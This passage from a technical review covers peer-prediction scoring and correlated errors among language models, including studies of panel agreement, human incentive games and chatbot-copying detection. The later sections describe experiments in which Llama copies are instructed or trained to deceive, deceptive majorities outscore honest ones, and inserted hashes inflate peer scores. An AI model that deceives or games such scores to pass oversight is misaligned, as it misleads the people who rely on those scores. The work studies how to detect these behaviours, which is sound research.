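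Song and colleagues tested the method with eight machine learning models trained on 37,280 soil measurements from a European survey. They simulated changes in moisture and found that the most sensitive model responded about 250 times as strongly as the least sensitive. When the manipulation was as large as the true carbon content, the usual ways of combining readings overstated the carbon by 31% to 57%, while the joint estimate understated it by 1.3%.

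The protection makes the estimates less accurate, however. Even at sites without manipulation, the joint estimate was off by 57% on average, compared with 24% for a mean that gives more weight to the more precise models. The test for manipulation was also weak. With a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 29% of manipulations as large as the true carbon content and 8% of those a fifth as large.

In a second test, Song and colleagues altered the measurements directly and ran the trained models on them. As the simulated soil became wetter, the joint estimate stayed between 17% and 26% too high, while the other estimates went from about 14% too high to around 50% too low. The method therefore removed most of the effect of moisture but kept the error the models shared from the start.

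Correlated noise made manipulation easier to detect. When the manipulation was half the true carbon content, the detection rate rose from 14% with independent noise to 47% with a correlation of 0.9. The test compares the sensors with one another, so noise that affects them all equally cancels out. But that noise remains in the carbon estimate, where the platform cannot distinguish it from real carbon.

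An owner can still escape detection with a trick that affects every sensor equally, and detecting each additional kind of manipulation requires sensors that respond to it in a distinct pattern. The moisture changes were also simulated, because no open dataset measures the same soils wet and dry.

The theorem has a direct counterpart in essay grading, where $s$ could be the effect of confident writing on the grades. A platform could estimate $s$ if some graders are more easily swayed by style than others and the platform knows by how much. Identical copies of a grader are all swayed by the same amount, so adding more of them cannot help the platform estimate $s$.

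### When the source accounts for everything

Conditioning on a source also removes correct information that the source has in common with the reporters. If $Z$ is the platform's sample, the payment satisfies

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid Z) \le H(X_1\mid Z).$$

A reporter can earn at most the uncertainty that remains about her report once the platform has its sample. If the sample fully determines her report, she earns zero. This is the correct payment for information beyond the sample, because her report adds none.

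Honest students also earn less as the chatbot improves. The table shows the conditioned payment for two honest students who make independent errors when the platform has the chatbot's verdicts.

| How often the chatbot is right | Students right 80% of the time | Students right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.180 | 0.405 |
| 80% | 0.115 | 0.259 |
| 95% | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

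When the chatbot is right 95% of the time, students who are right 80% of the time earn 0.034, which no longer covers a reading cost of 0.05. The platform can multiply the payments to make up for this, but when the chatbot is always right, the payments are zero and multiplying them has no effect.

If two reporters copy a chatbot's verdicts and the platform conditions on those same verdicts, the reporters earn zero whether the verdicts are all right or all wrong. The platform therefore can't tell from the payments whether the chatbot is perfect and the students are unnecessary.

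## Measurements of how often AI models make the same mistakes

With an answer key, researchers can distinguish shared errors from correct agreement, which a platform that sees only reports cannot do. In 2025 and 2026, several groups gave many language models the same questions and compared their mistakes. The models were not rewarded for agreeing or trained to agree, so the results measure how much error models share without such a reward, but cannot show whether a reward would make them share more. The questions also had known answers, whereas peer prediction is meant for questions without them.

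### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being correct, so the paper excludes questions that either model got right.

Most of the data came from two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random, but the average pair did so 60% of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options. Random choice among the wrong options would produce 12.7% agreement, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

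When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation above average. The same trend appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, with human ratings as the reference.

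Models from different companies can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Later work mostly uses the correlation between two judges' errors instead, coding each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. In the earlier example of two students who are right 80% of the time, this error correlation equals $c$, the fraction of essays on which a single draw decides both verdicts.

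The correlation determines how much a panel's size is worth. Suppose $n$ judges have error columns with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

The average of $m$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of judges:

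$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges which of two chatbot responses was better. The judges were five small open-weight models, each with two prompt styles. On the 1,133 pairs of responses that all ten judged, the mean error correlation $r$ was 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to $10/(1+9\times 0.206) = 3.5$ independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above $1/r$, or about 4.9.

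Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a stronger correlation among the errors of nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The mean correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. The same calculation gave 5.8 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

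In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

The errors of more accurate judges can be less independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs of responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would.

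| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, the six plus five open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

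The effective number describes how precisely a panel measures an average, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. The GPT, Claude and Grok panel had an effective number of 1.4 and a majority accuracy of 93.3%. The mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8 but reached only 91.5%, because five of its members were much weaker. Voting can still help when the effective number is low. Kohli's panel barely matched its best member, but the *SynthAVE* panel did better than each of its judges.

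The estimate can rise even as majority decisions become less reliable. It rose from 3.4 to 6.0 when Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that one subgroup of judges failed together.

### Forecasts and legal questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

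This measure overstates shared error because both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose the events are fair coin tosses, and two forecasters each say 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has variance 0.25 and the noise has variance 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of $0.25/0.29 = 0.86$. That is higher than the models' 0.77, even though the forecasters' noise is independent. Spiro compares the models' correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for people, but human errors on the same 568 questions would be a fairer baseline.

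*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tests what each model adds to a group. The strongest frontier models made closely correlated forecasts. The best way to allocate five samples was to split them among four models rather than take them all from the most accurate one. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less correlated with the others.

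In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not report how much agreement to expect by chance, which depends on how agreement is counted. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. But if the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two random guessers would average 67%, and a question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%.

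The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlated errors, but part of it comes from giving equal weight to models whose accuracy ranged from 58% to 90%. The average model was right about 75% of the time, so voting improved on most of the models. Still, 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have reached about 98%.

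### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

Some questions would cause errors even in models that had nothing in common. Among the ten hardest questions on Colombian law, two relied on a document missing from the prompt, one concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Differences in difficulty alone can produce correlations as large as those in the table. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model gets 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other models. The overall error rate is 30%, and the error correlation is

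$$r = \frac{0.25^2}{0.30\times 0.70} = 0.30.$$

Ten such models would be worth only 2.7 independent judges. A tempting wrong option has a similar effect on agreement. If 80% of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two models that miss it agree 66% of the time. On HELM, such pairs agreed 60% of the time on average.

The cause of the correlation makes little difference to a payment rule, because differences in difficulty between questions break conditional independence just as shared training does. The cause does affect the remedy, since switching to models from other developers doesn't help when a question's wording misleads all of them.

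Kim and colleagues' baselines treat all wrong options as equally tempting, as does the baseline in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which compares three models that answer questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the questions. Shuffling accounts for a model's habit of favouring certain letters, but not for wrong options that would tempt anyone.

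The answer key can also be wrong, so an answer counted as a shared error may be correct. On 134 of the 1,500 questions in the same image benchmark, all usable model answers agreed with each other and contradicted the key. Wrong keys seem to explain little of the shared error that Fortuna and Bertalanič found in numerical estimates. They flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing these changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

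In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected directly for tempting wrong options. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would coincide. Wrong answers still coincided more often than estimated. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. The correction doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate for every question. It may also remove some real shared error, if common training makes an option tempting to all 38 models.

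Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators as the measure of difficulty and sorted the items into three groups by it. Shuffling each judge's errors within each group kept this difficulty pattern but broke every other link between judges. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Hossain and colleagues instead used the open-weight judges' errors to adjust for difficulty. The correlation between frontier judges stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

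The most serious challenge comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026). Garg also worked on the 2025 study. The paper reanalysed that study's two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some pairs of AI models became slightly less alike than expected.

However, Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of the models under study. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. To demonstrate this, they trained 57 programs to predict people's incomes, 40 of which used the same method, called a random forest. When they analysed the random forests alone, the forests' errors looked unrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added programs of other kinds.

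Jo and colleagues also proved that independent errors can reproduce any pattern of joint failures if questions are allowed to differ in enough detail, so a table of right and wrong answers is not enough to determine how much of the correlation is due to difficulty. On HuggingFace, the models clustered more by developer and family than by skill, which they take as evidence that common origin has some effect. They reached no conclusion about Helm, where the models may be too similar to tell.

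Kohli's test is less vulnerable to this objection because his measure of difficulty comes from people. But people may agree about an item that is hard for every model, and such items would still look like shared error in his test.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement can be a strong sign of correctness even when models' errors are highly correlated. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve each problem without seeing one another's work. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, all four gave the same answer 85% of the time, and that answer was right in 99.5% of those cases.

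The panel was also good at choosing among another model's solutions. Liu used a single model to generate 12 candidate answers to each of 30 hard competition problems. The model's most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems, while the answer the panel favoured was right on 56.7%. No selection method could have done better, because the other problems had no correct candidate.

The panel achieved this even though errors had an average correlation of 0.47 across model families, compared with 0.68 across repeated samples from one model. Error correlation measures whether models fail on the same problem, not whether they give the same wrong answer. On open-ended mathematics problems, models that fail together often give different wrong numbers and so don't form a consensus. But in the two-way choices that Hossain and colleagues studied, two judges who are both wrong always give the same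 verdict.

Liu calls the rate at which the entire panel agrees on one wrong answer the shared-error floor. A stricter agreement threshold cannot remove these errors, because the panel is already unanimous. In Liu's statistical model, the floor for $M$ models is

$$s^M\,E\big[(1-p)^M\big],$$

where $p$ is the chance that a model gets a particular problem right, $E$ averages over problems, and $s$ is the chance that a model that fails makes the most common mistake. Suppose all four models fail on 10% of problems. The floor is then 0.6% if $s$ is 0.5, and 6.6% if $s$ is 0.9.

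| Benchmark | All four agree on a wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science, four options) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, up to ten options) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The floor was 4.0% on a set of olympiad problems, so it isn't always low in mathematics. In the science questions that Liu inspected, the panel often followed a common convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

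The figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro may be too pessimistic. The panel's most common answer was right on 37% of GPQA questions and 46% of MMLU-Pro questions, whereas Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, recorded about 85% on both benchmarks for the best single model. Problems with prompts or with reading the models' answers could have raised Liu's floors.

Chen measured how often all the models in a pool get a question wrong, whether or not their wrong answers match. Any method that picks one of the models' answers must have an error rate at least this high. In a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, the rate was 5.2% on MATH-500. It was close to zero on multiple-choice GPQA, since in a large pool some model usually picks the right option, if only by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the GPQA questions, every model failed on 12.7% of them. Multiple choice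 therefore makes it less likely that every model is wrong, though it also makes the wrong models more likely to agree.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two of them have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they all fail together on 12.5% of questions. But every pair can also be uncorrelated when the number of wrong models is always even, in which case all three never fail together, or always odd, in which case they all fail together on 25% of questions.

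Agreement among repeated answers from one model is weaker evidence that the answers are correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines groups of eight answers to medical questions, with each group apparently from a single model. All eight answers agreed on more than half of the questions in three standard benchmarks, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set of questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

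Asking the model to argue against its own consensus changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested. Giving it documents with evidence for a different answer changed 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and 3% to 6% of the right ones.

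## Experiments that score people and models against their peers

The models in those measurements received no reward for agreeing. When people and models are rewarded for agreement, they may also change what they report. The first controlled experiment on this used a game about Halloween candy.

### The candy game

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested a peer prediction rule on almost 2,000 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each player played a child who had visited one of two types of house, without knowing which. M&M's made up 20% of the candy at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest was gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check these claims, so he paid players according to how their claims compared.

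Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. The candy was the signal and the type of house was the truth. Each candy was a separate random draw, so the players had no errors in common.

The experiment compared four peer payment rules with a flat $0.90 per round. The amounts below are expected payments per round.

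| Payment rule | If all are truthful | If all claim the same candy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one peer, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% of groups all claim M&M's, at most 5% truthful |
| Match one peer, both candies pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of groups all claim gummy bears, under 4% truthful |
| Four players, identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group truthful |
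| Four players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% of groups all claim M&M's, none truthful |
| Flat payment, playing alone | $0.90 | | Two thirds of players truthful throughout |

The second rule is output agreement with different amounts of money. Neither candy paid more, yet nearly all the groups that coordinated chose gummy bears. Gummy bears made up only 55% of the candy overall, but that was enough of a shared cue for players who couldn't communicate. Players explained afterwards that they had settled on the claim the others were more likely to make.

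The third and fourth rules mostly prevented identical claims but didn't produce honest groups. Under the third rule, more than half the players ended up claiming almost at random, possibly because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

Under the second rule, players who all relabeled their signals, claiming the opposite of what they received, would have earned $0.98, the same as truthful players. Gao, Mao and colleagues used a statistical model to identify four typical strategies under each rule, and none of those under the four peer rules was close to consistent reversal. This supports the view that people rarely end up relabeling together by accident. However, a strategy close to reversal appeared among the players on flat pay, who had nothing to gain from it.

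The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it tested rules that later designs improved on. Under the bonus-penalty payment, a group that always claims gummy bears earns zero. Truthful players match on 63% of rounds and would match on 50.5% by chance, so they would earn 0.125 per round. The flat-pay comparison is also weaker than it looks, because those players differed from the others in more than pay. They were alone and saw nobody else's claims.

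The task also favoured flat pay because looking at a candy takes no effort, and peer prediction is meant partly to reward careful work. Gao, Mao and colleagues accept this and suggest the rules may do better where honest reporting takes much more effort than strategic reporting. Shnayder and colleagues point to another study from 2014 in which uninformed equilibria did not appear to be a problem.

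### Later experiments with people

Later studies, which Lehmann reviews, are more encouraging, particularly on effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) asked people which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Before answering, participants could draw marbles from the true box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. One group earned money by betting on other people's answers, another by betting on the correct answer, and a third received a flat fee. The group betting on other people's answers did more of the extra tasks than the flat-fee group, but fewer than the group betting on the correct answer. People who did more of these tasks answered more accurately.

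This study is unusual because the experimenters fully explained the payments and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. In a second study by the same researchers, peer betting raised by 10% the number of people who admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease. But a very similar rule had no effect on truthful reporting in a separate experiment, and Lehmann has no explanation for the difference.

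Karger and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,284 people for ten forecasting tasks. Some learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people selected for their record of accurate predictions. This group was significantly more accurate than people on flat pay and about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes. But Lehmann points out that participants may have treated the superforecasters as a close substitute for the truth. The result is therefore weaker evidence about people who have to predict others no better informed than themselves.

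Two other studies used the peer truth serum, another rule that needs several questions per person. Radanovic and colleagues (2016) tried it for peer grading in a real class, and Timko and colleagues (2023) tried it with online workers who reported facts about themselves. Both found small but significant improvements in data quality, though it isn't clear that participants understood the rule.

Participants' understanding is also a problem in experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, most of which told people that truthful answers would earn the most without explaining how the score worked. Lehmann argues that these experiments test the effect of that assurance rather than the scoring rule, since experimenters could give the same assurance without calculating any scores.

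Telling people that truthful answers score best can itself strongly affect their answers. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. Those who only had to name a figure said 77%, while those who had to pay gave 44%. Those who named a figure after hearing the assurance about truthful answers averaged 47%. Another of their experiments left out the assurance and showed participants their scores as they went along. The participants gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up names, which is better evidence for the scoring rule itself.

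None of these experiments varied how many mistakes the participants shared. In the candy and marble games, every draw was independent by design. The studies therefore test whether peer payments encourage effort and honesty, but do not show what happens when careful, honest people make the same mistakes.

### Workers who copy a chatbot

Workers who copy a chatbot's answers share its errors, and a researcher can add copied answers in known amounts. Zhang and colleagues did this with two sets of human labels to test their rule, which discounts what a chatbot would have said.

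The first set contains 3,459 social media comments responding to political news. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic. The second contains 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers to the same prompt. Two ordinary labelers and two experts rated each pair on a five-point scale, from a clear preference for one answer to a clear preference for the other. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4 and four weaker models label the same items three times each.

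On the comparisons, GPT-4's labels had more mutual information with a human's labels than two experts' labels had with each other. Paying for agreement would therefore have favoured a worker who pasted in GPT-4's answers over a real expert. But conditional on a separate set of GPT-4 answers, the mutual information was higher between the two experts.

The first result could mean that GPT-4 and people make the same mistakes, but a model that judges more consistently than a single expert would also match people more often. In the earlier example with independent errors, an accurate student likewise earned more from a less accurate peer than two less accurate students earned from each other. The comparisons have no answer key, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

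Conditioning also left some correlation, even when all three sets of labels came from the same model. The remaining correlation with human labels was often much larger when the platform's sample came from a different model than the copied answers.

Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers with simulated cheaters to test whether the rule could still detect copying. Some cheaters submitted a chatbot's label for every item, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label nine times in ten. The share of each type varied between zero and 20% over repeated trials.

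The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results when the chatbot was GPT-4. The "poor trial" columns give the value that the AUC fell below in a tenth of trials.

| Labels | Correlated agreement, average | Correlated agreement, poor trial | Conditioned rule, average | Conditioned rule, poor trial |
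|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Offensive | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Toxic | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Preferred answer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The benefit is large for the comparisons and slight for the comments. In the worst trials on the comparisons, ordinary correlated agreement scored cheaters above real workers more often than not, as expected when many reporters copy from the same source. Its performance also fell as the share of chatbot users grew. When there were few chatbot users, or each used a different model, older statistical methods worked well without any sample of chatbot answers, because the cheaters looked like outliers.

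Chatbot answers for half of the items were usually enough to do better than ordinary correlated agreement, and in the easiest cases a fifth was enough. If the platform doesn't know which chatbot the workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each candidate model and keeping the lowest.

The researchers applied the scores to existing labels and nobody earned money under the rule, so the experiment measures only detection. A worker who knew about the rule could change some of the chatbot's answers or use a model the platform hadn't considered. The analysis also treats the original labels as honest work, although some of the workers may have cheated. The chatbots were GPT-4 and weaker models. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models clearly surpass people, any agreement that remains among human labels after conditioning may no longer reflect the truth, and the rule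 could then reward shared human errors.

### Scoring written answers

Qiu and colleagues apply the log-probability score described earlier to free-text answers. They call the model that supplies the probabilities the expert. It reads one answer, the source, and predicts another, the target, and the model that wrote the source earns

$$\log P(\text{target}\mid\text{source}) - \log P(\text{target}).$$

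The source gains one bit if reading it doubles the target's probability and loses one bit if reading it halves that probability. Each model takes both roles with every other model, and its score combines all its rounds as the source. The answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long. Most of those words are reasoning, so the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the original Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a pool of 37,079 on subjects from mathematics to law. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters as Llama. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question, and trained the less truthful model on 120,000 such pairs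 to prefer the better-scoring answer.

Training without an answer key recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. The peer scores also worked better than using either SmolLM or a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

This is good evidence that a weak model can help restore a stronger one, but the setup was favourable. Three of the four copies were honest, so an answer that resembled the others was usually an honest one. The damaged model also only had to recover abilities it had before, and the same training hardly changed an undamaged Llama model. The researchers also scored the answers once and then trained on the fixed pairs, so the model could not try new kinds of answers and learn which ones the expert rewarded, as it could if training kept scoring its latest attempts.

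### When half the group is deceptive

In another test, Qiu and colleagues again used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, but changed the majority by instructing one, two or three of them to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones.

Similarity to the rest of the group explains much of this pattern. If two of the four copies deceive, each copy has one peer that behaves as it does and two that don't. Similarity alone would then produce a tie, and it would favour deception once three copies deceive. The deceptive copies did better even with the group evenly split, perhaps because their answers were easier to predict from each other.

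A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, gave better results. Honest copies still outscored deceptive ones when half the group was deceptive, and the results became mixed only when three of the four copies were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues also measured how much one copy would gain or lose by switching to deception while the other three stayed the same. With the small expert, honesty was the better choice overall for every mix of honest and deceptive copies.

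The second comparison matches the equilibrium theorem but is less relevant to copies that switch together because they share instructions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

The paper explains the small expert's advantage by comparing the expert to a juror who can't work out the case alone and has to rely on an informant. A weak expert's predictions depend heavily on the source, so a helpful answer improves them a lot, and a misleading one does more damage than it would to a strong expert, which can often work out the answer for itself.

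But this explanation goes beyond the theory behind the score. If the expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, the reward for a pair of answers $s$ and $t$ is the same whichever one is the source:

$$\log\frac{P(t\mid s)}{P(t)} = \log\frac{P(s,t)}{P(s)\,P(t)} = \log\frac{P(s\mid t)}{P(s)}.$$

An honest answer and a deceptive one should therefore receive the same score when each is scored against the other. The identity also undercuts the earlier argument that a well-informed answer can help predict a poorly informed one but not the reverse.

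In practice the two answers often earned different amounts. When Qiu and colleagues compared one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the expert and the model. It scored higher on more than half the questions in 35 of the 36 combinations, although one of those was practically a tie. The difference must come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities, or from rounds in the published algorithm where an answer serves as both source and target. Either could be useful, but the equilibrium theorem gives no reason to expect the advantage to carry over to other experts.

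### Mixed model families

Qiu and colleagues recognised that the score might only measure similarity to a mostly honest group. To check, they used one honest and one deceptive version of models from three families (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B). Deceptive answers no longer came from a minority, and copies of one model no longer dominated the group. Small experts still distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones well, and still had an advantage over larger experts.

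The experiments also included MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. The pattern was similar. These are the paper's strongest results because they show that the score can detect deception without relying on an honest majority of near-identical models.

However, a deceptive answer in these tests usually differs from what the model would otherwise say, while a shared error can be an answer that several models give honestly. Mixing model families would not remove the errors that models from different companies share. A test for these errors would have to compare the scores honest models receive for correct answers with the scores they receive for popular wrong answers.

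### How closely the score follows accuracy

The closest thing to such a test is the paper's comparison of peer scores with the answer key, which Qiu and colleagues used only after scoring. They averaged the scores and accuracies of three Llama models within each subject and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.50 overall but varied widely.

| Subject area | Correlation between peer score and accuracy |
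|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher peer scores went with lower accuracy. Shared misconceptions could produce this result, since a wrong answer that many models give is easy to predict. Differences between the question sets that are unrelated to errors could also produce it, and Qiu and colleagues don't say which explanation is right. They suggest that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects, which would bring those subjects closer to the theory's assumptions.

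The link is much weaker for individual answers. With four small models as participants, the best expert was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct. The correlation was −0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24.

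Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. This does limit the correlation, but a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still reach about 0.80 if half the answers were right and the scores followed a bell curve. The limit also can't explain why the correlation becomes negative with larger experts. Anyone using these scores would therefore need to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs a small answer key to choose the expert.

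### Adding a pattern that carries no information

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, come closer to testing a shared cue. They use a simpler question than Qiu and colleagues do. A language model sees two responses and decides whether they are about the same source, such as the same news article. The score is

$$P(\text{"same"}\mid\text{same source}) - P(\text{"same"}\mid\text{different sources}).$$

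This works like the bonus-penalty payment, but applied to text. A response that could describe any article gains nothing, because it looks as related to responses about other articles as to responses about the same one.

Robertson and Koyejo preregistered their main hypotheses and tested the score on translations, summaries and peer reviews from ten datasets. For each dataset, they gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 sets of instructions. In some, they told the model to do faithful work, sometimes in an unusual style, and in others they told it to distort the material or make minimal effort. The AUC for distinguishing pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one faithful and one problematic response was between 0.70 and 0.77 on nine of the datasets, but only 0.54 on peer reviews. The score generally did better than asking the same model which response was of higher quality, even when the model could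 consult the source.

They then altered the responses to one dataset, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, without adding useful content. Inserting short hashes computed from the context, much like the cue that identical copies could use to agree, raised the average score by 0.11. Adding similar tags raised it by 0.08, switching the case of every fifth letter by 0.07, and padding the text with a fixed string by 0.03. Another rule, based on how well one response predicts the next, gave an average score almost one unit higher with the hashes inserted.

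A pattern that carries no useful information can therefore increase the measured agreement, as the theory predicts. The scores still had some use after the changes, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.76, down from 0.77. But the changes were fixed in advance, and no model was searching for the pattern that would raise its score the most. Robertson and Koyejo say they haven't tested responses written to maximise overlap, for example by packing in details from the source whether or not they are useful. Their data processing argument doesn't cover such responses, just as it doesn't cover the hash of a question's wording.

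### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant rule to improve models' answers. One model generates answers to multiple-choice questions, and three others, called discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. The discriminators earn the determinant payment for their reports on batches of eight tasks. Over ten rounds, an algorithm shifts each discriminator's probabilities towards the reports that earn higher payments, without changing the model's weights. The discriminators' majority vote then determines the final answer.

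The vote became more accurate on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, it reached 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it reached 87.0%, compared with 78.0%. On GPQA it reached only 22.5%, which was the best of the methods tested but below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Most of the discriminators' own improvement came from the two weaker ones. On ARC-Challenge, a Qwen model rose from 82.9% to 85.0%, while two DeepSeek models rose from below 60% to about 86%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to the payment rule bringing out what the models already know. The figures are also consistent with the weaker models largely learning to agree with the strongest one.

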